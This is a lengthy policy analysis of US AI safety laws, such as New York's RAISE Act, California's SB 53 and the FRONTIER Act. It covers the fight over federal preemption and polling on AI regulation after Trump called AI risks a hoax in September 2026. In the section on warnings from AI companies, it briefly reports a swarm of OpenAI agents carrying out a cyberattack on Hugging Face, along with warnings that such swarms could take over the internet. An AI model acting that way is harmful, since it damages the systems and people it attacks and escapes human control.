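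The rewrite of New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it also dropped the outside audits in earlier drafts but kept a requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. These duties will begin more than 18 months after the first vote, whereas Idaho's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

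Support for California's similar law, SB 53, shrank as the bill grew. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that the Senate passed an early version 37–0. That version protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, later added rules requiring the largest developers to disclose their safety plans. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the final votes as 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, calls this a bipartisan vote, but Democrats had enough seats to supply every yes, so the totals alone don't show that any Republicans voted for the bill.

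A lopsided vote in a state that one party controls is also weaker evidence of bipartisan support than it looks. New York's Republicans couldn't have stopped RAISE, and legislators risk little by voting for a popular bill that will pass anyway. Still, they could have voted no at just as little risk, and most of the Republican senators didn't. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has since cited RAISE as an example of "woke" laws from Democratic states when arguing for federal preemption. If Republican legislators elsewhere hear about RAISE mainly from the White House, they may never learn how Republicans in New York voted.

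### Which rules divided legislators

Legislators divided most over rules that made private businesses test for discrimination, and somewhat less over reporting on race. They agreed readily on letting the public inspect a government tool and on telling people when AI was used to evaluate them. Republicans split over limits on police use of facial recognition. Their support for frontier safety rules has so far varied by state. It was broad in New York's Senate, but there was less sign of it in California.

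The newest area of agreement is companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. In 2025, only California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed laws on them. In 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed chatbot laws or similar ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Political scientist David Primo, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), says big tech has "scrambled the typical ideological alignments of the left and the right."

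Like the rules that divided legislators, a law requiring safety tests of frontier models would make demands on private companies. But it wouldn't necessarily raise questions about race, and it would mainly address dangers that the parties haven't spent decades arguing about. An advocate who followed the Idaho example would leave discrimination in hiring or lending to a separate bill. That would be a drawback for people who care most about discrimination, because the separate bill would probably be harder to pass.

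Developers are also better organized than they were when Clearview testified in Colorado with one ally. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) reported that Meta had funded two new political action committees and the wider AI industry had funded a third, and that they could together spend more than $100 million through the 2026 elections. In the 2021 survey, Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among groups worth listening to on AI. A united industry campaign against testing rules could therefore divide the parties even if nobody mentions race.

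## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws through federal preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar states from regulating some subjects altogether. Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models, and the testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary. The only binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from a few states, so if Congress overrode those rules without replacing them, no such rules would remain.

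People's views on preemption don't reliably predict their views on oversight. A safety advocate might accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules, while a governor with little interest in regulating AI might reject it because they believe in states' rights. The dispute has therefore produced some unusual allies.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, distinguishes preemption from a moratorium. Preemption replaces state laws with federal ones, while a moratorium pauses states' authority for a limited time and doesn't require a federal standard. Republicans in Congress tried a moratorium first.

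### Two defeats in Congress

On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending package by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. No Democrat voted for the package, but the vote is weak evidence of how the parties viewed AI, since the clause was a tiny part of a bill more than a thousand pages long. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said afterward that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no because of it.

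The package did not need 60 votes in the Senate because Republicans used the same budget procedure that Democrats had used for their climate law. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for the procedure. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried that the moratorium would block laws protecting children and musicians, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

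State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Seventeen Republican governors also wrote to congressional leaders against it. But the Senate was less united than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium because his deal with Blackburn had collapsed and he had nothing to gain by casting a lone losing vote. He was pushing for preemption again within months.

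In November 2025, Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes. Republican lawmakers were by then circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put it in the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so an unpopular provision can sometimes pass with it. But it needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats.

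The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, thought the attempt unlikely to succeed. *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025) reported early warnings from both Republicans and Democrats. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, told Whitford that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice". On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* notes that neither attempt offered a meaningful federal standard in return. That made it easy for people who disagreed about almost everything else to oppose them.

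### Trump's December 2025 order

Nine days after Scalise gave up, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He couldn't cancel state laws because an executive order is not a statute, so he directed other parts of the government to pressure the states. The fullest account of what followed is Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which draws on the public record of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposed each step.

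The order's most direct tool is litigation. Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law conflicts with existing federal rules or unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. Both are ordinary legal arguments, and a state can keep enforcing its law unless a judge accepts one of them.

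Trump's order also bars states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving leftover broadband funds. The money comes from BEAD, the government's $42 billion broadband program, which leaves some states with funds after they have paid for new connections. The threat applies to Republican and Democratic states alike, and it may matter more in rural states, where broadband is expensive to build.

California had the most laws at risk because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a national law, but barred them from proposing to override state laws on child safety or on states' own use of AI. These exceptions cover several of the areas where Republican legislatures had been most active, but they apply to the proposed national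 law and don't prevent the task force from suing.

### Effects and court tests in 2026

The order's clearest test was in Colorado, which had passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

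The lawsuits probably contributed to this, but they weren't the only pressure on Colorado. Polis, a Democrat, expressed doubts about the law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once. A state that is unsure about a law may drop it rather than pay to defend it, so the order could weaken state laws even if the federal government never wins a case.

On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on another legal theory. It proposed treating a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The scheme here is the long-standing federal ban on deceptive business practices. The commission reasons, roughly, that a state can't require a developer to change a model's accurate answers, because the altered answers might deceive customers. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state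 law. The theory would be hard to use against frontier safety laws in any case, since publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident doesn't change a model's answers.

The order did not stop states from passing AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning. They included Republican-controlled states, as the new chatbot laws show. By late November, no court had decided whether the task force's or the commission's arguments could defeat a state AI law.

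### What the 2026 bills would exchange

The White House published a framework on March 20, 2026, for a law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard". The bills that followed offered more federal oversight than either attempt in 2025, partly because supporters needed Democratic votes. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation in Washington, argued that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

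In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, called the bill the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but he thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good because of what it would preempt.

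The draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development to include training a model and deciding before release whether it meets safety thresholds. A state rule requiring tests before release would be at risk, while a rule about how insurers use a finished model would probably survive. The effect on laws between these two examples was unclear, because no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and courts would have no precedent for interpreting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave Illinois's new frontier law in place, but Bullock expected courts to read the preemption as reaching well beyond the state frontier laws.

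Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's order, and its requirements increase with the developer's size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

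In return, states could not impose new duties on AI developers in three areas of frontier safety: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, and rules for companies and people who use AI. Bullock had called this kind of exchange, in which federal rules replace state rules on the same subjects, "a very reasonable compromise".

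States would also keep some power to enforce the new federal rules, which would protect the rules somewhat from an administration that didn't want to enforce them. State attorneys general who opt in could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation under New York's law.

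The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined roughly as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final one would last 90 days and require a written finding, which the developer could challenge in court. Anthropic's October draft uses a similar threshold but gives the government less power. The Next Web reported that month that the government would first have to convince a court that the danger was imminent. Outside evaluators would need no license, and the draft would override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

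A Senate draft from September combined strong federal powers with broad preemption of state AI laws. Stan describes a power to block models and a proposed duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

| Proposal | Backers | State rules overridden | Federal rules in return | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
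| FRONTIER Act, July | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting | The same, plus emergency orders suspending a model | Introduced in the House, with a rewrite underway |
| Senate draft, September | Senate negotiators | State AI laws | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models | Draft |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Anthropic | Some state laws, with the wording to be revised | Outside evaluation, and blocking through a court | Under revision |

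LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam as the FRONTIER Act's other sponsors. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. The bill will expire if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### A floor or a ceiling

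On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does and override only weaker ones. A ceiling, by contrast, would prevent states from going further than the federal law. For example, if a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling.

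The Center for American Progress recommends the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal baseline and leaves states some authority. Privacy law is a less encouraging precedent. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* recounts that Congress repeatedly failed to pass a comprehensive privacy law while states wrote their own, and that business groups wanted a federal law to override the stronger state laws. Congress could easily spend years on the same disagreement over AI.

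With a federal floor, somebody would also have to decide which law is more protective. One state might require faster reports about fewer kinds of incident, while another might require more audits but let companies keep the results secret. Whether the laws were compared as a whole or one requirement at a time, developers would have reason to sue.

The larger difficulty is political, because Republicans and industry groups have supported federal rules largely to get a single national standard, and a floor would remove most of that benefit. Democrats will hold both chambers in January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, but they will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. Including a floor would probably make the bill appeal to more Democrats but to fewer of the Republicans whose votes it needs.

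### The best case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption often begin with the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules. The Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation*, written after the moratorium's defeat, argues that large companies may be able to afford this but small developers, nonprofit laboratories and academic researchers can't. It says this would reduce competition and slow progress in areas such as medicine. The argument is good against broad state rules on hiring or lending software but weak against frontier safety laws, which place most of their duties on the largest developers. Bullock also describes the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so the rules for frontier developers don't yet vary much between states.

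State AI laws could still diverge. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones similar to the industry's own practices had become law. A serious accident could change that quickly, and each state might then require a different test.

Supporters of preemption also make a democratic argument. Few companies would build one model for California and another for Texas, so a strict California law could in effect govern everyone, including Texans, who help elect Congress but not California's legislature. Some who make this argument would presumably object less to a California law they liked, but the argument is still sound.

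Bullock, who wants more oversight, makes the strongest argument. He argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within ten years, and possibly within two, only the federal government will have the expertise, money and legal authority to respond. Agencies need years to learn how to regulate something this complicated, so they should start now. Illinois shows the limits of relying on states. Its law requires audits of frontier developers, but the developers choose and pay the auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license them, set minimum standards and remove the ones that approve everything.

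California's law has a similar weakness. It requires developers to publish a safety framework, and xAI complied by publishing one that Bullock calls "barebones". The state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Obernolte-Trahan draft, by contrast, would let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards.

Bullock also points to June 12, 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Whether or not the danger justified this, officials improvised with powers meant for something else, and Anthropic had no hearing. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to use the act's emergency procedure instead.

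The best argument against preemption is that the party in the White House would control the federal system. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would write the rules and license the outside organizations. Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. A future Democratic secretary could be just as unwilling to enforce the rules against a company the party favored. State laws provide some protection, because one election can't put the same people in charge of California, New York and Illinois. Someone who fears that either party will weaken oversight while in power should therefore be reluctant to give up the state laws before the federal ones are working.

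### The alliances

Preemption has divided Republicans more visibly than Democrats. The center-left think tank Third Way called it the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology in Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*. Trump, Cruz and Scalise support preemption. Many Republican governors, who have their own AI laws to defend, oppose it, as do populists such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who distrusts large technology companies. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

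Transformer reported that Byron Donalds, a close Trump ally and the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida in June 2026, said he disagreed with Trump about preempting state AI laws. Some senior Republicans, by contrast, would go further than Obernolte and thought the June draft preempted too little.

Democrats mostly oppose preemption, though some are willing to trade it for federal standards. The FRONTIER Act's three Democratic sponsors accepted narrow preemption in the version they introduced. Other Democrats want states to remain free to go beyond federal standards. In 2025, Maroney objected to preemption without a federal standard, which leaves room for a deal. Groups on the left tend to oppose preemption more firmly. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal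 Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* defends local authority from a position critical of the whole industry.

Safety advocates split over the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it, while Leicht wanted to accept it. Bullock thought nearly all safety advocates would support it or stay neutral if Congress preempted only the rules it was replacing. By October, Hashim was measuring Anthropic's draft against the narrower FRONTIER Act and finding that it fell short, a sign that limiting the preemption had helped.

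The AI industry generally wants a national rule, and parts of it have funded super PACs to campaign for one. But companies differ on what they would accept in return. In its June policy blueprint, OpenAI called for a mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models but would not let the evaluators block a release. Anthropic's draft would allow a block through the courts. Both proposals would put new duties on developers, which the moratorium would not have done.

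### Voters, Trump's name and the wording of a poll

Voters seem to care less about which level of government regulates AI than about whether anyone does. Annenberg asked which level should take the lead, and a third of people were unsure. The question didn't mention any president. It also doesn't measure support for preemption, because a person can want the federal government to lead and still want states to be free to add their own rules.

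The wording of a poll on preemption could easily tilt its results. People who hear about a confusing patchwork of 50 laws will probably favor a national rule, while those who hear that Congress wants to stop their state from protecting children will probably oppose it. Mentioning Trump's order would probably widen the partisan gap, as naming Harris did. A fair question would describe both the proposed federal rules and the state rules that would disappear, without mentioning Trump. Asking half the sample the same question with his name added would show how much of the partisan gap was a reaction to him.

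### Party, faction or level of government

The evidence points more to splits within the Republican Party and between the states and Washington than to a split between the two parties. Both kinds of split are common in disputes over federal power. Governors and state legislators usually defend their own authority, whatever the subject, while members of Congress are more comfortable with national rules they would write themselves.

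Neither 2025 vote clearly showed where the parties stand on preemption. A roll call on a standalone preemption bill would be much more informative, particularly if leaders of both parties let their members vote freely.

Some Republicans have begun to describe the dispute in party terms. Trump's administration has attacked "woke" laws from Democratic states. Adam Thierer, a prominent advocate of preemption at the free-market R Street Institute, published an essay in July 2025 titled "Don't Let Blue States Control Our AI Future" and later another titled "Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision". This language could persuade Republican voters that state AI laws are a Democratic cause. That argument is awkward to make in Utah, Texas or Florida, where Republicans have been writing AI laws or defending their right to do so.

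The parties' positions could also change. Democrats have defended state authority while Trump has been president and California and New York have been writing frontier laws. If a Democratic president proposed a strict national law, many Democrats would probably become more comfortable with preemption, and some Republicans who now want a national rule would go back to defending states' rights. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising both protection from catastrophic risk and "clear rules of the road" for developers. Members of both parties can want both, which gives his bill a chance, but the floor that Trahan now proposes would make clear rules harder to deliver.

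## Trump's September 2026 attack on AI safety warnings, and the polls after it

Prominent Republicans took both sides in the preemption fight, so Republican voters got mixed signals. Trump sent a much clearer signal in mid-September 2026, when he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. If a party leader can quickly change what voters think about controlling AI, Republican support for regulation should have fallen over the next few weeks, or at least fallen further behind Democratic support. The polls don't clearly show either, although they could have missed a modest change.

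### The warnings from AI companies

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. Two of his reasons, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), were that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

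Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar view that weekend. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, had also called for more government oversight. On Monday, Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to ensure that humans control AI.

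Few Americans would have associated these warnings with one political side. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found in early October that 83% of respondents were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Altman. Musk is much better known, and among Republicans his favorable ratings exceeded his unfavorable ones by 31 points.

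In Merkley and Stecula's account of climate change, Republicans were reacting to Democratic politicians they already distrusted. The AI warnings, by contrast, came mostly from executives most voters had never heard of. Trump had called Anthropic "radical left" in February, but most Republicans had little reason to associate AI safety with Democrats until he linked the two in September.

### What Trump wrote

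Trump's first response was fairly mild. On September 13, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but didn't say what kind, and he attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces". The next day he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He wrote that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one.

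Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking panic about AI and grouped fears about AI with climate change, his impeachments and the Russia investigation. Republican voters had heard him call those things hoaxes for years, so they could tell whose side he was on even if they knew almost nothing about AI. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, notes that by September 20 he was calling the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax. In polling that week, 47% of Republicans opposed data centers, so a good part of the backlash was coming from his own party's voters.

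People could accept some warnings about AI and reject others. Someone might find an AI takeover far-fetched and still want developers to test whether a model can help criminals break into a hospital's computers. Trump's own June order asked developers to let the government examine models for hacking ability, a request that would make little sense if every danger were imaginary.

Trump's remark about a strong president expresses a view about how to oversee AI. He said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and it had forced one of the company's models off the market for a time. A president who steps in case by case can act quickly and needn't burden companies that have done nothing wrong. But this approach depends on one person's attention and judgment, and developers can't know in advance what the president will object to. Republicans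 who trust Trump with this power would also have to trust the next Democratic president with it.

### The case against the warnings

Trump's main argument was about China. He wrote that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". The best version of this argument is that if the United States slowed down and Chinese developers did not, the same risky systems would still arrive a little later, and the United States would have less say over them. Altman's answer was international coordination, so he and Trump may have disagreed less about the problem than about whether China would keep to an agreement.

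Trump's allies also questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks attributes alarm about AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" and linked it to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. The commercial motive is plausible, because a company that sells access to a closed model could benefit from rules that make it harder for rivals to give similar models away.

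Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes congressional Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab. They seemed to trust AI but deeply distrust the largest AI companies. People with both views could still support oversight, since anyone who distrusts Amodei and Altman has a good reason to want outsiders to inspect their models.

Trump questioned the companies' motives by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But if strict rules really would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, they could hardly enrich the companies too. Their leaders would then be arguing against their own interests, which usually makes a warning more believable.

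Critics of the warnings also had interests at stake. On September 14, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump during a live interview, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI. Huang may be right, but slower AI development would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Because people on both sides stood to gain, their motives are weak evidence of who is right. The events at Hugging Face are better evidence, and outsiders can investigate them without trusting anyone's intentions.

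### Republican dissent

Within days, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is roughly one in twenty of the 270 or so Republicans in Congress. But they were responding to reporters rather than voting, so the others may simply have kept quiet. Raw Story leans left and may be more inclined than most outlets to report Republican disagreements, though it also ran the story about Republicans who shared Trump's suspicions.

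Taking a risk seriously also doesn't mean a lawmaker will vote for a testing law. These lawmakers mattered mainly because they kept the Republican message from being uniform. Steve Bannon did the same by calling for federal action on AI, which Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, also called for. A Republican voter who followed the news closely could find someone to trust on either side of the issue.

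### From "hoax" to "joint guardrails"

Trump's message changed within weeks. In late September he hosted the leaders of several technology companies at a summit in Washington, where he argued that AI companies should "self-regulate". On September 29 he also signed an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Around the same time, he said that several major developers had agreed to follow safety principles that included independent audits. The agreements were voluntary and set no penalty for breaking them, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. They were therefore far weaker than the audits in the FRONTIER Act. Still, if Trump thought all talk of danger was a hoax, he would have no obvious reason to welcome audits.

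In November, Trump discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement on military decisions.

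These positions can be reconciled fairly easily. An understanding between two powerful leaders fits the idea that AI needs a strong president, and it places no legal duty on American companies. It also answers the objection that restraint only helps China. But guardrails imply that AI poses some danger, and by Thanksgiving a Republican who had accepted the September posts would have found that harder to explain.

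### What cue theory predicts

Trump's attack should move Republicans toward his position, especially those who heard about it and had no firm opinion. It could also push Democrats the other way. If both happened, total support for regulation might not change, so one has to look at the poll results for each party separately.

Theory is much less clear about how large the effect should be and how quickly it should appear. The news stories in Skytte's study had little effect, but Trump's posts should have had more because they came from the party's leader, blamed the other party by name and compared AI with an issue that already divided voters.

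The effect of Trump's attack is hard to measure because he was answering warnings that were only two days old, and those warnings may have made everybody more worried. If they raised Republican support for regulation by five points and Trump then lowered it by five, a poll would show no change among Republicans. The partisan gap is a better guide in that case, because the same warnings should have raised support among Democrats, widening the gap. It is still imperfect, since Democrats also heard Trump and may have reacted against him.

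### Support for regulation before and after

Ideally, one pollster would have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after September 14 and reported the results by party. The closest available comparisons use similar questions from different pollsters.

A CNN poll released on September 24, summarized in The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026), asked whether the federal government had done enough to regulate AI development, much as Annenberg had in the summer. Among both Democrats and Republicans, the share who thought it hadn't done enough was five points higher than in Annenberg's survey, so the gap between the parties was 22 points in both polls. Different wording could explain the five-point increase, and CNN may have conducted some of its interviews before Trump's posts. But if Trump had quickly convinced many Republicans that AI needed no rules, the Republican share should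 have fallen.

Another poll, of 1,007 likely voters, began the day after the posts. The one-page results sheet, *Trump and AI* (2026), doesn't name a pollster or sponsor. Its methods closely resemble those of the AI Policy Institute's June survey, which also used web panels, adjusted for attention checks and had exactly the same number of respondents. The same organization may have run both, but that is a guess. Because the September poll is anonymous, it deserves less weight than the others. It found that 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation, compared with 77% who put the public interest first in the Fox News poll in May. The small drop probably isn't meaningful, because one in ten Republicans in the September poll answered "not sure" and the Democratic figure was also lower.

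| Question | Polls | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg in June–July, then CNN in September | 80%, then 85% | 58%, then 63% | 22, then 22 |
| Safety or the public interest over innovation | Fox News in May, then *Trump and AI* on September 15–16 | 83%, then 80% | 77%, then 73% | 6, then 7 |
| Stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, ending October 5 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
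| More regulation | Navigator Research, October 1–5 | 74% | 61% | 13 |

The Reuters/Ipsos and Navigator polls ran on nearly the same dates, about three weeks after the posts, and both found 61% support among Republicans. The polls probably had different biases, so their agreement is reassuring. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said the Trump administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes the overall finding that most voters wanted new regulations.

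Navigator had also asked its question in December 2025. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that overall support for more regulation had risen six points since then, to 66%. This limits how far Republican support could have fallen. Suppose that Republicans were 37% of the sample in both months and that their support had dropped by 10 points. Everyone else's support would then have had to rise by about 15 points to produce the overall increase:

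(6 + 0.37 × 10) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 15 points

That is possible, but it would be a very large change. A smaller Republican decline would fit the total more easily. Most of those ten months came before September 14, so Republican support could also have risen through the summer and then slipped.

Other polls from the same weeks found high support but gave no direct comparison. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on September 22, found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI. Rasmussen's results often look better for Republicans than other firms' do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

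### Keeping AI under human control

AP-NORC asked most directly about human control. It interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, after the "hoax" posts and just before the order that renamed AI. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said this (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

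This is strong evidence that keeping AI under human control hadn't become a partisan goal, but much weaker evidence that the parties agreed on how to do it. Hardly anybody wants AI to escape human control, and Trump responded that he was controlling it himself. A Republican could therefore agree with him completely and still call human control extremely important. In November, the governments of both countries could endorse the phrase in some form without committing to any test.

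People disagreed more when the question touched Trump's argument about speed. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. The margin of error on this gap should be smaller than the 8.3 points calculated earlier for AP-NORC's May poll, because the sample was larger. If the parties made up similar shares of both samples, one can scale the old figure by the polls' overall margins:

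8.3 × (2.9 ÷ 3.8) ≈ 6.3 points

The difference is real, and Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and to competing with countries like China. Trump gave these reasons for not slowing down, but many Republicans held such views before he posted. Even after two weeks of hearing that only China would benefit from a slowdown, more than half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

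Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked about a more specific rule. It found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Totals this lopsided limit how divided the parties can be. Even if Republicans were only a quarter of the sample and every opponent was a Republican, no more than 36% of Republicans could have opposed the standards (9 ÷ 0.25). Similarly, 7% of all respondents said that guardrails for AI were unimportant, so at most 28% of Republicans could have said so. The true figures are surely lower, because some of these respondents must have been Democrats or independents.

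Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answers barely changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. Pollsters asked few other questions in the same form before and after the posts, but this one concerns daily life more than catastrophe, and other events during those six months could also have affected the answers.

### A possible change in how Republicans see AI

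One result does look like a response to Trump. Navigator found that Republicans' views of AI improved sharply between its September and October surveys.

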